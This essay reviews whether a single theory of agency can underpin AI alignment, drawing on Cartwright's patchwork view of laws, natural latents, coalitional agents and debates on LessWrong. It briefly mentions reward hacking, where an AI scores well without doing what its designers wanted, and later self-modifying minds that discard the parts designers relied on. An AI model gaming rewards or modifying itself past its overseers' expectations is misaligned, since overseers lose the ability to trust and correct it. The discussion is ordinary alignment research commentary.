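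Ngo proposes that agents consist of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and that these are themselves made of smaller ones. Marvin Minsky proposed something similar in *The Society of Mind* (1986), and Ngo hopes to add the mathematics. The obvious way to merge two utility maximisers is to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and John Harsanyi proved that, on reasonable-looking assumptions, no other way produces another utility maximiser. Ngo objects with an example in which Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. Whoever has more weight in the average gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and a tiny bribe could determine which one is chosen. Each of them also has a reason to lie about how much they want cake.

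The story depends on the proportional utilities. If each extra slice were worth less than the one before, a weighted average could recommend an even split. But it still couldn't give fairness any weight of its own or stop anyone from lying. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that each party does best by following honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. For a whole mind, he suggests something like prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. He offers this as a rough sketch. Cole Wyeth, another researcher, doubts that capable agents need inner coalitions.

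### Concepts that different minds would share

Wentworth also wants the core of a theory of agency, but he has spent most of the past few years on abstraction, because he thinks most plans for alignment get stuck there. His standard example is a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time nearly everything an observer knew about the molecules is useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas and not on the observer's mind.

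Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) turns this idea into a theorem. A latent is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two well-separated chunks of gas, but may use different latents to explain the connection between the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers meets two conditions. Mediation means that once you know the latent, learning about one chunk doesn't help you predict the other. Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from either chunk alone. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions.

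Redundancy is necessary because Bob can choose the complete state of one chunk as his latent. That state trivially accounts for everything the two chunks share, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from that chunk alone, and by the same reasoning from the other chunk alone. Redundancy is also sufficient, because anything each chunk reveals on its own is shared by both, and any latent that accounts for all they share must contain it.

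The result also holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The coin's bias fully accounts for the link between the batches, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

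The theorem shows that two minds can understand each other under certain conditions. Alice and Bob must already agree in their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and many systems have no natural latent. The theorem also doesn't mention goals or actions, so at best it is one piece of a theory of agency. Wentworth himself lists questions it leaves open, including how minds should represent the information and what laws connect the high-level quantities. For example, a physicist might learn from natural latents that temperature belongs in the gas laws without learning the laws themselves.

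A commenter on Wentworth's update thinks the whole approach generalises too early, citing Francis Bacon's charge that the Aristotelians leapt from a few examples to the most general principles. The commenter complains that natural latents lump together a particular rigid object and a category such as "tree", and also argues that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not find them natural. The second objection is more serious for alignment, since those may be the concepts people most want an AI to share, and the gas example gives no reason to expect that an AI would share them.

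### Four things "unified" can mean

These programmes don't all promise the same kind of theory. "Unified" could mean at least four things, and different evidence would count against each.

| The theory is | What it would give | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A law | A prediction of what every agent does | An agent that does something else |
| An ideal | A pattern that agents approach as they become more capable | Capable agents that come no closer to it |
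| A set of limits | Constraints that no agent can escape | An agent that escapes one, or conditions that hardly any agent meets |
| A standard | A rule for how agents ought to choose | A case where breaking the rule is reasonable |

People have used expected utility as a law, an ideal and a standard. Economists often use it to describe or predict what people do, but it fails as a law because some people, like Allais's gamblers, break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right, though, that faulty predictions don't settle how people should choose, which is the question that most interests philosophers. In AI safety, expected utility usually serves as an ideal, on the view that agents who depart from it lose out to agents who don't, so capable AIs will come to resemble utility maximisers even if humans never do.

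Active inference is meant to provide a law of how brains work. But its rigid beliefs can represent any goal, so it predicts little about a particular agent until someone specifies those beliefs. Utility functions have the same problem.

Ngo's proposal is mostly an ideal for now. He conjectures that idealised bargainers would often settle on the markets, auctions and votes he describes. If real minds, firms and countries all worked this way, the proposal would be closer to a law, though it would cover how agents are organised more than what they choose.

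Wentworth and Lorell offer limits in the form of a theorem that Alice can use to identify which of her concepts are sure to translate, though it doesn't predict what she will think. Such limits resemble the general laws that Cartwright accepts, which everything must be compatible with but which may not determine what happens. Wentworth is also looking for laws of how neural networks pick up patterns from the world during training, a search he describes as wide open.

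### Is agency one subject?

All of this assumes that agency is worth having a theory of. SJ Beard, writing on LessWrong, denies that agency is a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided and not just what interests us. On Beard's account, people are bundles of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb, and AIs built on next-word prediction are just as messy. Beard considers agency a very useful way of making sense of such systems, but thinks researchers go wrong when they mistake it for the underlying reality. They then assume that true agents maximise utility and that every agent we have encountered is a defective version.

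Beard got the idea from Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, not from Cartwright. Parfit held that being the same person over time consists only of physical and psychological connections between earlier and later stages. "Same person" is a useful summary of those connections, but it can fail in strange cases. Beard thinks that asking whether a system is an agent is likewise a way of asking how it makes decisions and acts on them, and that a summary that works between humans may mislead when people apply it to AIs.

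Beard also attacks the best-known argument that agents must maximise utility. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. A trader can give them B for A, then C for B, and then A for C and a small fee, leaving them where they started but poorer. This "money pump" is a fair argument for transitivity, but Beard points out that it doesn't establish completeness. Someone may prefer writing well to writing badly, and practising law well to practising it badly, without having any preference between the two careers. If they refuse every swap that isn't a clear improvement, no trader can pump them. Many philosophers agree that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require only that a person could complete their preferences without breaking the other rules.

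One could reply that this cautious trader is still maximising something. Beard answers that almost any behaviour counts as maximising something, which is true if we can describe the outcomes however we like. Allais's gamblers, for example, could count as maximising expected utility if we treat "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But if outcomes are only sums of money, the claim that they maximise expected utility is false, so it isn't trivial. Beard's point about completeness is sound, but it shows only that an agent can do without a utility function, not that trained AIs will.

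One commenter objected that Beard had not explained what a natural kind is. If a natural kind is just a concept that is useful in science, as W. V. O. Quine held, then agency qualifies as well as many concepts in biology do. The commenter also thought Beard had confused agency with rationality. The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern rational choice, and some accounts of agency, including active inference and Ngo's coalitions, don't rely on them.

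Beard partly conceded both points. Beard replied that a natural kind should have either a clear boundary or a clear property that things have to some degree, and that agency has neither. But Beard doubted that "natural kind" was itself a natural kind, and admitted that the term might not have been the most helpful way to put the argument. Beard also agreed that the claims about utility were really about rationality, but maintained that people in AI safety often assume, without saying so, that agents will try to become rational.

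After these concessions, Beard's argument still works against treating utility maximisation as the ideal that every agent is heading for, but it is much weaker against a general theory of agency. Beard lists money, weeds, species and temperature as useful constructs. Physicists have an excellent mathematical theory of temperature, though nobody has one of weeds. Wentworth also treats temperature as a prime example of a concept that any mind would find natural. So calling agency a construct leaves open whether it is more like temperature or weeds.

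Philosophers and computer scientists have had a similar argument about intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity found in all intelligent systems, with pluralists, who think there are many kinds with no common measure. Its main realist example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which scores an agent π by a weighted sum of how well it does in every possible environment μ: Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction travelled. This works well on open sand but would work badly in a forest, where animals do better with landmarks. Whether the ant outscores a forest animal on Legg and Hutter's measure therefore depends on how much weight deserts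 are given.

Realists can reply that both animals are solving the same problem, finding a good route under uncertainty, and that physics has universal laws despite the variety in the world. The pluralists whom Oldenburg and colleagues describe accept this about physics but deny that intelligence is built from simple universal parts in the same way. Cartwright would dispute even the claim about physics. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a problem, because if every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent and calling a species intelligent explains nothing.

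Few researchers hold either extreme view. Someone may believe that intelligence is one process and still test AIs one domain at a time, because no good universal test exists yet. Still, Oldenburg and colleagues think the split affects alignment research, with realists looking for universal principles of control and pluralists for safeguards that suit a particular use, such as medicine or driving. They suggest that reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its designers wanted, supports pluralism because it keeps defeating general-purpose methods. But it could just as well support realism. If the same failure appears in many systems trained in different ways, it looks like a general fact about agents that learn from rewards, which a general theory ought to explain.

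## Does the patchwork argument carry over to agents?

Forum writers cite Cartwright rarely and briefly. The clearest case is a LessWrong comment thread about Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. When someone praised the theorem as a universal law, another commenter answered that some people dispute the idea of universal law, and named *How the Laws of Physics Lie*. A defender of the theorem, who hadn't read the book, replied that simple laws can have complicated consequences. The defender's first example was the trick of adding a zero to multiply by ten, which works only because of the general rules of multiplication, so someone who doesn't know those rules may turn 2.0 into 2.00. The second was that the law of gravitation is still universal when somebody kicks a ball into the air.

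Spurrett's answer to Cartwright is roughly that a force law gives one contribution to an outcome, not the whole of it. A better objection concerns computation. Some shortcuts give exact answers, such as adding a zero to a whole number to multiply it by ten, but a mind that lacks the computing power to apply Bayes' theorem has to use shortcuts that give different and worse answers. To predict such a mind, you would need to know its shortcuts as well as the theorem. That is a good reason to doubt that probability theory alone predicts real agents, but it doesn't depend on anything Cartwright argues.

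### Economic models as designs for machines

Cartwright's work on economics comes closer to agency. She says she concentrated on physics and economics and left out biology and the other social sciences, which look more open to her interpretation but may teach different lessons. *Heterogeneity according to Cartwright* (2014) finds her picture of nature just as apt for the social world.

In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright treats the models of both physics and economics as blueprints for nomological machines, the shielded arrangements that produce regular behaviour. Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They use the concept of an equilibrium to work out what happens when several agents use their capacities at once, much as physicists add forces to work out their combined effect.

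Cartwright's longest economic example, which she worked on with Julian Reiss, concerns taxes. A tax on a product normally raises its price, but Francis Edgeworth noticed that the price can also fall. In 1932 Harold Hotelling showed how this can happen, using a model economy of competing firms and of buyers who get all their utility from the goods on sale. Suppose there are two goods, and each extra unit of either lowers what buyers will pay for that good by $1 and for the other by 90 cents. Making an extra unit of the first good raises the cost of producing another unit of the first by $2.50 and of the second by $1. Making an extra unit of the second good raises these costs by $1 and 50 cents. A $1 tax on the first good then lowers its price by about 13 cents and the price of the second by about 34 cents. This happens because firms switch to the untaxed good, and the extra supply of it lowers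 what buyers will pay for both.

With other numbers, the same tax would raise prices. Cartwright concludes that the tax has a single capacity whose effects depend on the structure of supply and demand. A theory of agency could therefore describe exactly how every buyer and firm chooses and still not be enough to predict which way prices will move, because that also depends on local details.

Her treatment of supply and demand raises a further problem. A physicist can study the gravity between two balls by removing their electric charge, but an economist never sees supply or demand working alone, because each observed price reflects both. Beliefs and goals are similarly hard to separate. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely, or may think it unlikely but hate getting wet.

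Cartwright admits that economists test their models less directly than physicists do, and with much less clear results, but she treats the two sciences alike. *The Limits of Exact Science, from Economics to Physics* discusses a model of how people lose skills during unemployment alongside the quantum theory of superconductivity. She expects exact order only where such models fit. *Ceteris paribus laws and socio-economic machines*, another chapter of the 1999 book, takes up the complaint that economics must be deficient because its laws hold only when nothing interferes. Cartwright thinks the same is true of the laws of physics that describe regular behaviour.

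Hédoin, in *Models in Economics Are Not (Always) Nomological Machines*, objects that economists often use models to learn about possible worlds, not to isolate capacities in this one. Some models of agents can be used the same way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, considers every environment that a computer could simulate. This takes unlimited computation, so nobody could build it, but we may still learn something from it about what intelligence could be. However, a model used this way gives no reason by itself to expect that real agents resemble it.

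### The argument in premises

Cartwright is writing about economies here, not about agency in general. Applied to agency, her reasoning would go something like this:

1. Evidence for a law supports it only within suitable arrangements.
2. The evidence for theories of agency supports them only under idealisations: unlimited computation, fixed preferences, and a clear boundary between the agent and the world.
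3. Nothing independent justifies extending these theories to agents that don't fit the idealisations.
4. So nobody should expect one theory to cover all agents.

The first premise is close to Cartwright's view of physics. She says that there are no laws to represent outside highly structured arrangements. But in her reply to Hoefer, she allowed that a theory can cover any case its concepts correctly describe, even if that case hasn't been tested.

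The premise also does not fit theories of agency well, because many of their main results are theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has a mathematical proof, so experiments are needed only to find out which agents meet its conditions.

The second premise is right about computation. An agent that is uncertain about 300 yes-or-no questions, and allows for any connection between them, needs a probability for each of 2³⁰⁰ combinations of answers. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fixed preferences are unrealistic too, as in Ngo's example of a conservationist who learns that the species she wants to protect is really two species.

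The boundary between agent and world is less of a problem. In the comments on Cole Wyeth's LessWrong post *We are confused about agency*, one person argued that the boundary exists only in people's models of the world. Another replied that a chair is separate from the floor because the bonds within each are much stronger than those between them. In the same way, far more information flows within each of two people's brains than between them in a comment thread. Given a list of test cases, Wyeth counted a nematode worm, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, was undecided about a thermostat, and rejected evolution by natural selection. He thinks agents are a cluster of similar things with no sharp edge, and that safety research doesn't need one. A theory could work with a fuzzy boundary, much as physicists can work with imperfect shielding.

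Some claims about agents need none of these idealisations. For example, no agent that runs on a computer can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The second premise therefore applies to theories that predict what agents choose, but not to theories of what no agent can do.

### Do flaws in the old theory point to a better one?

Agency differs most from physics on the third premise. Hoefer could defend universal laws by pointing out that the same few kinds of particle make up nearly everything. Bacteria, companies and chatbots are made of the same particles too, but they don't share any larger parts that would make them choose alike. If one theory of choice covers them, it is probably because they face similar problems.

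Wyeth thinks agents tend to solve common problems in similar ways, but he doesn't expect a clean theory of bounded agents, which have limited computation, memory and information. He thinks expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that researchers may need several paradigms for different aspects of real ones. He also criticises the phrase "we are confused about agency", which researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often use to argue for delaying AI until the mathematics is better. He is about 65 per cent confident that the phrase is wrong, because fields from statistics to game theory already share powerful concepts such as probability.

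Ngo replied that the phrase instead means that researchers have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, whose anomalies suggest that a much better one is waiting to be found. He compared them to physicists before Einstein, who could have defended their ideas of space and time by pointing to all their accurate predictions. Wyeth answered that Einstein was working on a specific problem (light has the same speed for every observer) and that few advances outside physics replace one elegant theory with another. Ngo then accepted that part of his criticism had assumed there was a clean theory of bounded agents to discover.

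Years earlier, Ngo had warned against this kind of comparison himself. Another LessWrong user had argued that the people who looked for a simple mathematical rule behind the planets were right in the end, even though their first guess, circles, was wrong. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to formalise. People who want to know what makes a startup succeed do better with experiments than with ever more elegant equations. I would not call the two positions contradictory, since

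 anomalies can show that a theory is flawed without showing whether one theory or several will replace it.

Another commenter argued that new theories usually contain the old ones. Einstein's mechanics gives Newton's results at low speeds, and a theory of agents with a limit *b* on their computation should likewise give the same results as the theory of unlimited agents as *b* grows. Wyeth answered that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to be like, but doesn't show that one exists.

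He is right, and the requirement is easy to meet. Suppose two bounded agents each prefer a gamble to a sure thing when they put the chance of winning above 60 per cent, and the true chance is 62 per cent. One overestimates the chance by 1/*b*, and the other underestimates it by 1/*b*. With unlimited computation, both gamble. At *b* = 10, the first puts the chance at 72 per cent and gambles, while the second puts it at 52 per cent and refuses. Both have the same limit, so knowing the limit doesn't help anyone predict a bounded agent's choice.

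### Biology before and after Darwin

Wyeth compares agency to life. Organisms share evolution, DNA and thermodynamic limits, but they work through many different mechanisms. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work on alignment, objected that people could have said the same about biology before Darwin, when it lacked its most important idea. Wyeth replied that Lamarck already had a partly correct account of how species adapt, and guessed that today's understanding of agency is more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. He also thought the gap between Lamarck and Darwin was short, but Lamarck published his main account in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*.

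Benson-Tilsen argues more broadly that people find it hard to imagine the insights they lack. After Linnaeus classified the species, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over. A biologist in 1900 knew about evolution but not about gene regulatory networks, through which genes switch one another on and off. This is a good argument against assuming that today's assortment of theories is permanent.

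But although Darwin's theory of natural selection applies to every species, nobody could work out from it alone that the American knife fish swims by rippling a long fin. A theory of agency might likewise be true of all agents but not much help in predicting any one of them. Wyeth hopes for a theory that explains agency almost as well as evolution and genetics explain life, but he and Benson-Tilsen agree that this wouldn't be enough for alignment. Another commenter thinks alignment may require the kind of mastery that would let a biologist build working mitochondria from scratch.

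The premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than the one in the list: nobody yet has good reason to be confident that one theory will predict what all agents do. They don't rule out such a theory because, as Lipton said of physics, a complete set of laws could exist even if we have failed to find it.

### Two arguments that are not Cartwright's

Kaarel, a LessWrong writer, argues that thinking is inexhaustible, so nobody will ever finish understanding it. Wyeth similarly worries that a theory of agents will keep absorbing more material, because agents invent theories. If it includes the rule for updating probabilities, it isn't clear why it should leave out the rest of statistics. Benson-Tilsen agrees that there may be no finite set of concepts for agency, but suggests a core made up of the things that a mind converges on over time, that determine its ultimate effects and that survive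 when it modifies itself.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, replies to Kaarel that a finite learning algorithm may generate all of this thinking. The rules of chess fit on a page, though no player will ever exhaust the game. A finite theory of how minds learn may therefore be possible, but the only way to find out what a mind will conclude after a century of mathematics might be to run the algorithm for a century. Kaarel's argument could be correct even if a single set of physical laws governed everything, so it doesn't depend on the world being dappled.

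Margot Stakenborg, who trained in theoretical physics and the philosophy of physics, calls physics a patchwork, but doesn't cite Cartwright. She argues against the idea that capable minds will converge on the same concepts, including Wentworth's version of it. Her main reason is that theories at different scales don't connect smoothly. To recover Newton's gravity from Einstein's, physicists first had to rewrite Newton's theory in geometrical language. Even then, the single structure that measures both space and time splits into two in the limit. Similarly, a theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness where the rays focus, but real light forms fine fringes there because it behaves as a wave.

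These examples strengthen Wyeth's answer about limits, since the limit of a theory can look very different from the theory. They are weaker evidence against common laws, because wave optics covers both the rays and the fringes. Stakenborg also points out that physicists must choose how finely to divide a gas's possible states before they can calculate its entropy by counting them. But for a fixed amount of gas, changing the size of the divisions normally only adds a constant to the entropy, which cancels when physicists compare one state with another.

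Her other explanation for convergence is more persuasive. Today's neural networks may share concepts because they learn from photographs and text that people made. If so, the agreement is still useful for alignment, but it could disappear when developers train systems on other data. Networks trained on data far from everyday human experience, such as quantum simulations, would provide a better test.

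### Building one predictable agent

Cartwright's picture also suggests that progress is possible without a general theory. If regular behaviour comes from arrangements, engineers might build one agent that behaves predictably without understanding every possible agent. Wyeth makes this point without mentioning her, arguing that it is often easier to design some system that works predictably than to verify an arbitrary one. For example, anyone can write a program that counts down from ten and stops, even though no program can decide whether every other program will stop. Morett similarly treats institutions, such as the US government's auctions of radio frequencies, as machines with blueprints, and uses shielding as one criterion for judging their designs.

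Designers still need some general knowledge. Cartwright remarks that resistors and capacitors thrown in a paper bag won't conduct a current, but an engineer who arranges them properly relies on them to behave as they did in earlier circuits. One commenter under Wyeth's post wants to understand agents as a nuclear engineer understands a power plant, well enough to predict its output, its radiation and the ways it might fail. Nuclear engineers can make these predictions because they have a good general theory of nuclear physics.

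Benson-Tilsen raises the harder problem that a mind that can modify itself may discard the parts its designers were relying on, and they can't tell which parts will last without understanding minds quite well. Wyeth prefers to study narrower questions, such as how one system can reliably let another correct it. Still, a nomological machine needs fixed parts, stable capacities and a shielded environment, and an agent that rewrites itself and acts freely on the world could undermine all three. The constructive approach looks most promising for AIs that people can keep fixed and confined, which are not the ones alignment researchers worry about most.

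Jonas Hallgren, who works on how groups of agents coordinate, proposes using theories from agent foundations, computational social science, biology and research on cooperative AI together. He wants to connect them by finding structures they share, without reducing any of them to another. He points out that states, markets and living bodies all get many parts to work towards common ends, whereas most technical alignment research considers one person and one AI. He argues that reducing a market to individual decisions loses what makes it a market. Hotelling's economy illustrates the danger, because the direction of the price change depends on how the goods interact. To avoid connections that merely sound good, Hallgren would test each one with thought experiments, then simulations, then something built in the real world.

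Feedback control is one candidate for a shared structure. He thinks it can describe both AIs that maximise utility and the goal-directed behaviour of living things, though he calls this tentative. If it worked in all four fields, it would be a general theory of agents, but one that left most of the detail to each field.
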